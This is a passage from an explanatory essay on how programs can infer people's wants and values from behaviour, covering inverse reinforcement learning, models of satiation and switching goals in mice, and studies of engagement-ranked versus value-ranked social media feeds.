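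From Alice's route, the program infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the doughnuts. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have been going there for noodles, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café.

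Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw Alice's route or Beth's after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations and gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it. In the second, 31 people explained a version of Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained a version of Beth's, without seeing any earlier trips or being told what the traveller knew. For each route, the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the program, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both.

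In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone go twice to the doughnut shop and once, by the longer route, to the café. Fifty-four percent thought she preferred the café, and the program gave this a 59 percent probability. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

The 54 percent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split, but they clearly weren't just counting trips. A bigger limitation is that the travellers were invented, so nobody could check the judges' answers against what a real person wanted. The experiments show that the program's assumptions are similar to the judges'. One is that Alice's preference is the one she has from a distance and that the pull of a nearby doughnut is a mistake. We could predict exactly the same steps by saying instead that she wants the café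 from afar and a doughnut close up, and that she gets what she wants both times.

### Any reward can fit

Even if a person is perfectly rational, more than one reward function will fit her behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward for each act equal to the logarithm of how often the person does it in that situation. This reward fits perfectly, but it is usually wrong. Suppose Mira often takes the 8:10 train because it goes to her sister's town. The function would reward her for boarding the 8:10 rather than for reaching her sister's town, so it would predict that she would still board the train after the railway rerouted it. Observing her in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

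More observation doesn't help if we don't know how rational the person is, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns rewards into actions and contains all of her biases and lapses. Her policy π is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. An explanation fits if:

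> p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to observe. They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The table applies their argument to Mira.

| What Mira wants | How she pursues it |
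|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She does what she does regardless of reward |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the worst option |
| Her sister's good, among other things | Fairly well, with ordinary human lapses |
| The opposite of all those things | As badly as the Mira in the row above pursues them well |

The noisy-rational formula also allows for someone like the last Mira. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls a person anti-rational when β is negative. If β is −1 and helping her sister has a reward of −2.20, Mira will still help nine times in ten.

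A machine that relied on the wrong explanation of Mira's behaviour could do a great deal of harm. Whatever the machine did, its shortfall would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits that behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Any planner and reward that fit can generate the policy with one more short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The last explanation is the fourth with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as simple.

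They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones because it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is weaker. A long explanation can still be the shortest one that generates someone's behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be complicated and still be the simplest account of what happens. But even if the sensible explanation of Mira were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, so we would need an assumption to rule the opposite out, such as that people usually try to get what they want. All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so a machine that only had to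 predict what Mira does could ignore the problem, but it would have to choose between them if it tried to help her.

Looking inside a person's head might provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, whose hand will beat Bob's unless he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet rather than folding. If she wants money, she calls because the odds favour her. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may call because his confident play suggests that he has the tens. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, and the steps of her reasoning could show which one she has. But we would need to know what each step meant, and nobody can yet read a brain in that way.

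Sometimes even complete knowledge of how an agent works doesn't show what it wants or values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. The switch might override what the agent wants, as brain surgery could, free it from something like tiresome social obligations, or change what gives it pleasure. All three descriptions fit, even though we know everything about how the agent works. If Mira stopped ringing her sister after joining a new circle of friends, we could ask which of these had happened to her.

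People nonetheless judge each other's wants and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that machines will need such assumptions too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests also observing people as they do tasks with known rewards, to learn how their behaviour relates to reward. For example, we could pay Mira for solving puzzles and see what mistakes she makes. That would help only if she wanted the money and made similar mistakes when helping her sister.

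Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people use their limited time and thought sensibly. A program would then give more weight to choices that someone thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann think this kind of approach would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also give the wrong result for Huckleberry Finn, who cared about Jim although his deliberation favoured turning Jim in.

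### Valuing one thing because of another

De Font-Reaulx identifies a different problem, which would remain even if a program could infer rewards reliably. He uses "value" broadly, for anything a person would rate as good or bad if she came across it, and says readers can substitute "desire". In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she prefers it, can show that she values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the first *because* she values the second. A program might therefore infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

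His remedy is to represent her values in a causal network, in which arrows run from each outcome to the outcomes that she believes it affects. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value, *r(o)*, plus the difference that she expects it to make to other things she values:

> V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects
>
> Impact(o, x) = expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if o doesn't happen

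Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Her expected loss from flu is 10 without the vaccine and 4 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A program that had only recorded a reward of 6 for being vaccinated would still predict that she would get vaccinated. The calculation has to use the vaccine's causal effect on her risk. If vaccinated people also washed their hands more carefully, comparing flu rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people would overstate that effect by including some of the benefit of handwashing.

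With such a network, a program could infer values that a person has never had the chance to show. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. In the same way, Mira's assistant could infer that she would want to know at once if her sister collapsed. The network would also help the assistant recognise when something else would serve the same purpose. If Mira rings to cheer her sister up, a visit would do instead, and ringing would be pointless while they were in the same room.

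This improves on a list of numbers, but the network still needs some intrinsic values to start from. A program would have to infer those from behaviour, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Intrinsic values also aren't the same as values in the narrower sense. Mira enjoys a good lunch partly for its own sake, but it isn't one of her values in that sense.

Causal arrows also can't represent every kind of "because". Edelman and colleagues mention people who value honesty because it causes trust, and people who value family because it is part of a flourishing life, which isn't a causal relation. Mira's call is likewise part of caring about her sister, so an arrow from the call to a later benefit would leave out part of her reason for ringing. If she rings because she promised their mother, her reason lies in the past. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that ordinary reward functions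 can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because they score each moment separately.

### What the person can add

Mira can explain some of what her behaviour doesn't show. If her assistant orders her a sandwich at two o'clock, she can correct the mistake at once by saying that she has just eaten. But the assistant might also conclude from the flats she has liked that she cares about quiet streets, when she liked them for the station with trains to her sister's town. She might well agree with the assistant, just as people in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never given.

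An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the assistant is 80 percent sure of a guess about Mira, but the guess is wrong and she says so. If the guess is about a want, and people are right about such wants 95 percent of the time, her answer should lower the assistant's confidence to about 17 percent. If it is about a value, and people are right about such values only 60 percent of the time, the assistant's confidence should fall only to about 73 percent. In the second case, the assistant could reasonably keep believing something false about Mira even though she had told it the truth.

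Not every want is as easy to correct as hunger, and people can report some of their values very well. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) note in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* that stated preferences also depend on whether the options are framed as gains or losses, and on when someone asks. If Mira says at noon that she wants food and at two that she doesn't, she is right both times. But if she says during a quarrel that she no longer cares about her sister and takes it back the next day, the assistant has to decide which answer to believe.

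A person may also still be finding out what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how rewarding each one is. A robot tries to help her, but it sees only what she picks, not how much she enjoys it. Chan and colleagues found that people who choose better on their own aren't always easier to help. A person can do better with the robot if her choices clearly show what she has enjoyed so far.

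In a new canteen, Mira could do this within a week or two by going back for the dishes she liked and avoiding the others. She quickly finds out at each lunch whether she chose well. Woody's evidence that he cares about order is more scattered. If he never puts it together, he can't tell a machine whether its guess about his values is right.

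## Learning methods that separate passing wants from lasting values

Usually nobody keeps a record of when Mira last ate, so a program that observes her has to infer from her behaviour both what she wants and when her wants change. Researchers have built several methods that could help, although they built most of them to explain animal behaviour or improve recommendations, not to tell wants from values.

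### Goals whose weight drifts

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses a single fixed reward function, which hides changes in an animal's thirst just as it hid changes in Mira's hunger. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume instead that a mouse in a maze has a few goals. Each goal has a "goal map", which gives every place in the maze a number. The maps stay the same, but the weights on them change:

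> reward of a place at time *t* = the sum over all goals of (weight of the goal at *t* × the place's number on that goal's map)
>
> weight at *t* = weight at *t* − 1 + a small random amount

Suppose the water port has a value of 1 on the water map and 0 on the home map, and the maze entrance has the reverse. If the weights are 3 for water and 1 for home, the port is worth 3 and the entrance 1. If the weights later shift to 0.5 and 2, the entrance becomes more attractive, though neither map has changed. The program alternates between adjusting the maps with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the maps fixed, until together they explain the mouse's moves well. Like most such programs, it assumes noisy-rational choice, meaning that better moves are more likely but not certain.

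The data came from an earlier experiment in which two groups of ten mice roamed a maze of 127 points in the dark for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could get water at one dead end. The other group was not short of water and had none in the maze. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, fitted the model to 80 percent of these trips and tested it on the rest. In both groups, it predicted the remaining trips far better than two methods that use a fixed reward.

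The thirsty mice had a water map and a home map. When a mouse entered the maze, the weight on water was high, but it then fell while the weight on home rose. After about six seconds, the entrance was the more rewarding place. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map, on which much of the maze, but not the entrance, was attractive.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight on water to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds seems very short for either. The port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. Its movements alone don't show whether it had stopped wanting water or had learned that none was available.

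A goal map is rather like a standing desire, and its weight is like the strength of the occurrent one. If someone fitted the model to a few years of Mira's life, the result might include a lunch map whose weight rose and fell every day and a sister map whose weight hardly moved. The model could therefore use both the satisfaction contrast and the constancy contrast. The equations allow the random changes in weight to be typically large for one goal and small for another. Ashwood and colleagues used the same typical size for every goal to keep the fitting manageable, so the starting assumption is that Mira's care for her sister is no steadier than her hunger, until the data show otherwise.

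### Goals that switch

Animals can also drop one goal abruptly and take up another. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted separate reward functions to the same mice and found intentions it labelled "thirsty" and "tired". In its model, the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. The model therefore leaves out satiation, since it treats a mouse that has been drinking for ten minutes as no more likely to change goals than one that has just started.

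Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of memory in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of a switch also depends on where the mouse is, and the reward for being in a place depends on where the mouse was just before. They fitted it to 238 recordings of 500 moves each, whereas trips in the 2022 study lasted only about 20 moves. Without telling the program where the water or the home was, they recovered three modes, which they named water, home and explore.

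In explore mode, arriving at the water port from elsewhere was worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a mouse was at the port, staying was worth 0.4 and leaving was worth 1.0. This pattern makes sense because the port runs dry after each drink, and a single number for the port could not represent it.

SWIRL uses a mouse's location as a stand-in for thirst. Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse far from the water port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again. Location is a rough guide, and they found that reward functions with a longer memory predicted the mice's moves even better. But longer memory quickly increases the computation needed, since a maze with 127 places has 16,129 ordered pairs.

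They also tried the model on mice wandering in an empty arena, using recordings of which of nine behaviours, such as sniffing or grooming, came next. A version with a single fixed reward scored −2.206 on new recordings. This appears to be the average natural logarithm of the probability given to each behaviour. If so, the typical probability was about 11 percent, no better than guessing among nine. The best switching model had five modes. The estimated rewards correlated with dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of them, and at between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three. Since dopamine is closely tied to "wanting" in Berridge's sense, this is some evidence, though patchy, that the estimated rewards correspond to something in the animal.

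Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the fixed memory with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything the animal has done so far. They first tested it on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration count. Each time the agent hit a barrier, its chance of giving up on its goal rose by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90. The program never saw the count, but its estimate of the agent's goal followed it closely. On the maze mice it scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. Read in the same way as before, these scores mean that the typical probability given to a mouse's actual next move rose from 48 to 52 percent, where guessing among four moves would give 25. (*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes another recent method that recovers changing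 rewards from mice in a maze.)

Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of people operating robot arms, and it divided the recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Someone moving a cup with a robot arm has the same goal when she switches from grasping to carrying, so a switch in the estimated reward can be a new step towards an unchanged goal. If Mira walks to the station, waits, boards a train and rings her sister's doorbell, a switching model could identify four separate intentions but not her overall intention to visit her sister.

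These methods loosely use the satisfaction contrast, because the animal's goal tends to change once it gets what it was seeking. They hardly use constancy, since the maze recordings cover only seven hours. They don't use transparency at all, which is unsurprising in studies of mice.

### Items that lose their appeal and recover

A service that picks Mira's music has to deal with satiation directly. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, build it into the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options without knowing at first how rewarding each one is. In the simplest version each option has a fixed average reward. In theirs, each option has a satiation level, which rises when the program picks it and fades when it doesn't. Leaving out random noise:

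> satiation now = γ × (satiation one step ago + 1 if the program picked the item then)
>
> reward now = base reward − λ × satiation now

The number γ is the share of satiation that carries over from one step to the next, and λ is how much satiation lowers an item's reward. The table shows two songs, each with a base reward of 3, with the two pairs of γ and λ values that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their model. The program plays each song three times in a row and then stops playing it. From step 4 on, the figures are the reward Mira would get if the program played the song at that step.

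| Step | Played? | Reward of song A (γ = 0.5, λ = 3) | Reward of song B (γ = 0.8, λ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 4 | No | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 5 | No | 1.69 | 0.66 |
| 6 | No | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 7 | No | 2.67 | 1.50 |

Mira likes both songs equally when they are fresh. A program that averaged the three plays would rate them at 1.75 and 1.88, far below 3, giving the slightly higher rating to the song that takes longer to recover.

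Holding a favourite back can increase total satisfaction. Suppose there is time for three songs, and Mira's favourite is worth 1.75 when fresh, with γ at 0.5 and λ at 1, while another song is worth 1. If the program always plays whichever song is best at that moment, it plays the favourite twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then either song for 1, for a total of 4. If it plays the other song second, the favourite partly recovers before it is repeated, and the total is 1.75 + 1 + 1.5, or 4.25. When all the songs have the same settings, always picking the best one at that moment produces a simple rotation, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other plan does better.

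When the settings are unknown, the program first plays each item repeatedly to estimate how fast the item loses and regains its appeal, and then plans. This requires a measure of how rewarding each play was, but a real music service records only whether Mira skipped the song and any rating she gives. The method in effect assumes that someone can already tell how much she enjoyed each song.

The model relies on the satisfaction contrast and assumes constancy, because the base reward never changes. Repetition can only lower a song's reward, so the model can't describe Callard's student, who came to love classical music by listening to it. The model also treats each item's satiation as separate, as in sensory-specific satiety, so a large lunch wouldn't change the appeal of cake.

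A λ of 0 wouldn't mark a value, even though serving a value doesn't use it up, because the options in a bandit are acts. Mira's care for her sister isn't one of the options. Ringing her sister can be, but her wish to do that ends with the call, just as her want for lunch ends with lunch.

### Impulses that outlast interest

A guest at a party may eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply this example to online platforms. In their model, a user views posts or videos one at a time, and two systems share control of what she does. System 2 holds her considered preferences. It decides whether she visits, and would have her leave once she has had enough. System 1 reacts to the latest item, and if that item appeals to it, she continues to the next one without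 deciding to.

Four numbers describe the situation. Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2 while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that she is still interested, and each item has a probability *p* of triggering system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". If she visits:

> expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)
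>
> expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each line covers the time she is interested, and the second covers the time she keeps scrolling after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 1.6 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.833 | 6 | 3.6 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
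| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen her visit from five items to six, but one leaves her better off and the other worse off. A platform that measured only visit length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making its content more moreish, her visits would get longer until *p* reached 0.75. Beyond that, a visit would do her more harm than good, and she would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximises use always leaves the user with a benefit of zero. This holds even if the people running the platform want to help users and have taken use as a sign of benefit.

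Moreish content may also be better content. If *v* rises by 0.8 for each unit of *p*, Mira's benefit climbs from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero at about 0.87, by which point she is viewing more than eleven items a visit. More generally, if *v* rises by α for each unit of *p*, further use lowers her benefit once:

> W ÷ (1 − p)² > α ÷ (1 − q)

The left side is the extra time she loses by overstaying, and the right side is the extra value she gets while interested.

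Use can be a poor measure of benefit even when people don't act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a user who always picks the better of the two items she sees. If a platform shows her two popular items, she will use one of them, and her choice won't show that a niche item would have suited her much better.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, satisfaction weakens the considered preferences of system 2 during a visit, while the impulsive system 1 is as likely to continue after fifty items as after one. This reverses the expected contrast, in which satisfaction weakens wants but not values. A program that identified values as the preferences satisfaction doesn't weaken would therefore pick out the impulse. The two systems differ in endorsement, but Kleinberg and colleagues don't infer this from behaviour. They assume from the outset that system 2's preferences are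 the person's own. The model doesn't consider constancy over the years. It also requires a fair amount of self-knowledge, since the user has to judge correctly how much good a visit will do her.

### What return visits show

If system 2 decides whether to visit, returning should be better evidence of benefit than staying. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They model visits as a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Gratification from what a user sees on one visit raises her rate of return briefly, while real benefit raises it for much longer.

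An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the two. Suppose a prank video at first adds 0.8 visits a day, all from gratification, and this effect halves every day. A useful article at first adds 0.2 visits a day from gratification, which also halves every day, and 0.2 from benefit, which halves every 30 days.

| Time since she saw it | Extra visits a day from the video | Extra visits a day from the article |
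|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 7 days | 0.01 | 0.17 |

After a day the video looks better, but after a week almost all of its effect is gone. Because the two effects fade at different speeds, a program that compares enough visits can work out how much of each effect an item produced. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is possible if their model is correct, and they test the method on simulated data. Such a test can show that the method recovers numbers the researchers put in, but not that benefit to real people behaves like the slow-fading effect.

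Habits are slow to fade too. If Mira opens an app at the bus stop every morning, being there may keep prompting her to open it long after it has stopped doing her any good, and the method would count those visits as lasting benefit. It would do the same for an app she opens because her employer posts the rota there. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that with an addictive substance, past use also changes how a person feels when she goes without, so she may come back to avoid feeling worse. Even in their model, a return visit shows only that the user expects to be no worse off for it. In the last row of the table of visits, Mira gets nothing from the platform but has no reason to stay away.

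People can also benefit from a website and not return. If Mira uses one to find a specialist for her sister, she may never need it again. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest runs down with extended use, so a quiet week after a busy one may only be a sign of satiation. One way to test for habit would be to remove the prompt, for example by seeing whether Mira bothers to reinstall the app on a new phone.

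Agarwal and colleagues' method relies on constancy, measured over weeks rather than years. It handles satisfaction poorly, because a user whose want has been met for good may stop returning, which makes the service look as if it failed. The method doesn't depend on what users say about themselves, so it might show that Mira keeps coming back for weeks because of articles about her sister's illness, even though she believes she uses the site for recipes. That could be a sign of care she hasn't fully noticed, though anxiety would produce the same visits.

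### Values as weights on several aims

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning values that someone has already listed as relevant to a situation. A program first learns what each value means in that situation from pairs of action sequences, with ratings of how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then observes an agent's behaviour and estimates how much weight the agent gives each value.

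In their example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the highway, although it scores worse on efficiency, the value that matters more to her. Someone who inferred her priorities from this choice alone would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

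Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, against saving as many people as possible at any risk. The program recovered the weights almost exactly and ranked more than 99 percent of pairs of action sequences correctly. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program still ranked at least 95 percent of pairs correctly, but some of its estimated weights were far from the true ones.

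| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Estimated weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights predict much the same routes. The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gives it a weight of 15 percent. With a real driver, we could mistake this error for a value she didn't know she had.

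These conditions were favourable because the program had the simulated agents' exact probabilities of acting in each way, while a real observer would have only a sample of behaviour. It also learned the meaning of each value from 7,000 or 10,000 rated pairs, which human experts would need a very long time to produce. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a similar approach on real data for single decisions, but not yet for sequences of decisions.

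The method also assumes away most of the difference between wants and values. It assumes that agents act on their values and that other things, such as needs and personal goals, can only break ties. Suppose Mira usually takes the greener road but takes the fastest one when she is hungry. The program would record her as caring somewhat less about sustainability and somewhat more about efficiency, and could not record her hunger. The method builds in constancy by giving each agent one set of weights, and it does not represent satisfaction. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that later versions could let the weights depend on the context.

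The program partly avoids the problem of transparency, because nobody has to ask the driver what she values. It could show her that she gives more weight to comfort than she thought, but only because comfort was on its list of values. If Mira drives past her sister's house on the way home to see whether the lights are on, and the list contains only sustainability, comfort and efficiency, the program can explain her detour only in terms of those three.

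### Finding a value its holder hasn't noticed

Woody, who cares about order without having realised it, would be a good test case for these methods. The switching models look the most promising, because they need neither his own account of what he values nor a list of values. If someone recorded Woody's movements at home and at work for a year, a program might find that he regularly stops what he is doing to put things away, and that he does so about as often in December as in January.

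It could find this only if the record described his surroundings in the right way. All these methods start from a list of possible states or options that someone else has drawn up. If the list includes which room Woody is in but not whether the room is tidy, a goal map cannot show tidiness as attractive. Likewise, a list that sorted Masha's lunches by price would leave out the distinction between meat and dairy that she asks about.

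Someone would then have to label the pattern. Ke and colleagues could recognise a water mode because they knew where the water port was. Woody's pattern might be a love of order, a fear of what visitors will think, or a way of putting off work. Even with the right label, the program couldn't determine whether he endorsed what he was pursuing, just as it couldn't distinguish Watson's devil-fearing man from his neighbour.

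The answer would also be hard to check. Researchers can deprive mice of water and see whether a water map appears, and they can compare a simulated driver's estimated weights with the true ones. But they don't know Woody's true weights, and he can't confirm the label himself. A better check would be to predict what he will do in situations where the rival explanations imply different behaviour. If he cares about order for its own sake, he should tidy a hotel room that nobody else will see, on a day when he has no work to avoid.

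## Evidence from feeds and assistants: what people choose and what they say they value

Social media companies know what hundreds of millions of people click on, reply to and linger over. They call this activity engagement, and most of them rank posts by how much of it they expect. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether a user would stay on it for at least two minutes. If Mira often stops at posts about a politician she can't stand, a ranking like this will show her more of them.

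### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people wanted what Twitter's ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set reflects whom each person chose to follow, so any difference between the sets comes from the ranking.

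Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how they now felt about their political opponents. The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranking's choices scored higher.

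| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
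| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with recent tweets. By that measure, people prefer the ranking, but their stated preference for it is slight. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the ranking would be rated above a recent one only about 52 percent of the time. For political tweets, people said they preferred the recent ones.

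Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ones the engagement ranking chose, and those tweets made them a little happier. These results don't support the claim that engagement ranking always shows people things they would rather not see. On political tweets, however, the ranking's choices didn't match users' preferences. The results may not generalize, because participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them.

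Wanting to see more tweets of some kind isn't a value. Someone may care a great deal about being an informed citizen and still not want to see another furious post about the budget. Milli and colleagues compared what holds people's attention with what they want when asked to stop and think, and both can be wants rather than values.

They also simulated a timeline from the ratings, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's and had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common. Even when asked what they wanted to see, people apparently accepted insults aimed at the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, there was much less of it, though the users had not asked for this. Each person had only about twenty tweets to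 choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may also have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. When young adults arranged news posts themselves, their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than a random order did, so they must have tended to put near the top what the ranking put lower down. Their feeds still contained about as much material from across the political divide, so letting people choose didn't shut out the other side. Many of those interviewed were political independents, which may explain part of the difference from the Twitter result.

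### Ranking a feed by a person's values

A feed could instead start from what a person values. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each of 19 values, taken from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Each value also has a weight between −1 and 1 for each user:

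> score of a post = the sum over all 19 values of (the user's weight for the value × how strongly the post expresses it)

Suppose Mira gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about volunteering at a hospice, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A doctor's announcement that she has won an award for her hospice work, rated 4 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 1 and appears much further down in Mira's feed.

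In the first of two experiments, 141 people rated their values on Schwartz's questionnaire. They then saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side, one ranked by a value they had rated highly and the other in Twitter's order, and said which contained more content reflecting that value. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Thirty-seven percent got all four comparisons right, compared with about 6 percent expected from guessing. People recognised the feed ranked by caring 90 percent of the time, but did no better than chance when the value was the wish to avoid upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value had in the ranking. The more values they adjusted, the harder it was to tell the feeds apart.

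So the ranking roughly follows people's instructions. This doesn't show whether they like the result, because their task was to recognise a value, not to say which feed they preferred. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what people want to see may differ from what they value. Mira cares about her sister and acts on that by ringing her, but at the bus stop she might rather read jokes than posts about devoted sisters.

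People also disagree about which values belong on the list. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser tool that re-ranks a feed live by values from six lists, ranging from six to 32 entries. In interviews, users preferred having the whole library of values. An experiment with 257 people included a question about which values they had looked for and not found.

Longer trials in daily life are rare. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, ran one for ten days with 15 users of YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. Their tool lets users say in their own words what they want to see more of or avoid. It then adds and removes videos, and imitates the user's clicks so that YouTube's ranking adjusts. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, a message offers to add "video games" to their list of things to avoid. A comparison group had a version that worked only when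 they opened and started it themselves.

| | With prompts and automatic adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The last two rows show how well watching time reflects what people wanted. In the comparison group, videos people wanted made up 20.3 percent of the feed and 21 percent of watching time, so watching time revealed almost nothing about which videos they wanted. In the other group the two figures were further apart, so people with more to choose from gave somewhat more time to what they had asked for.

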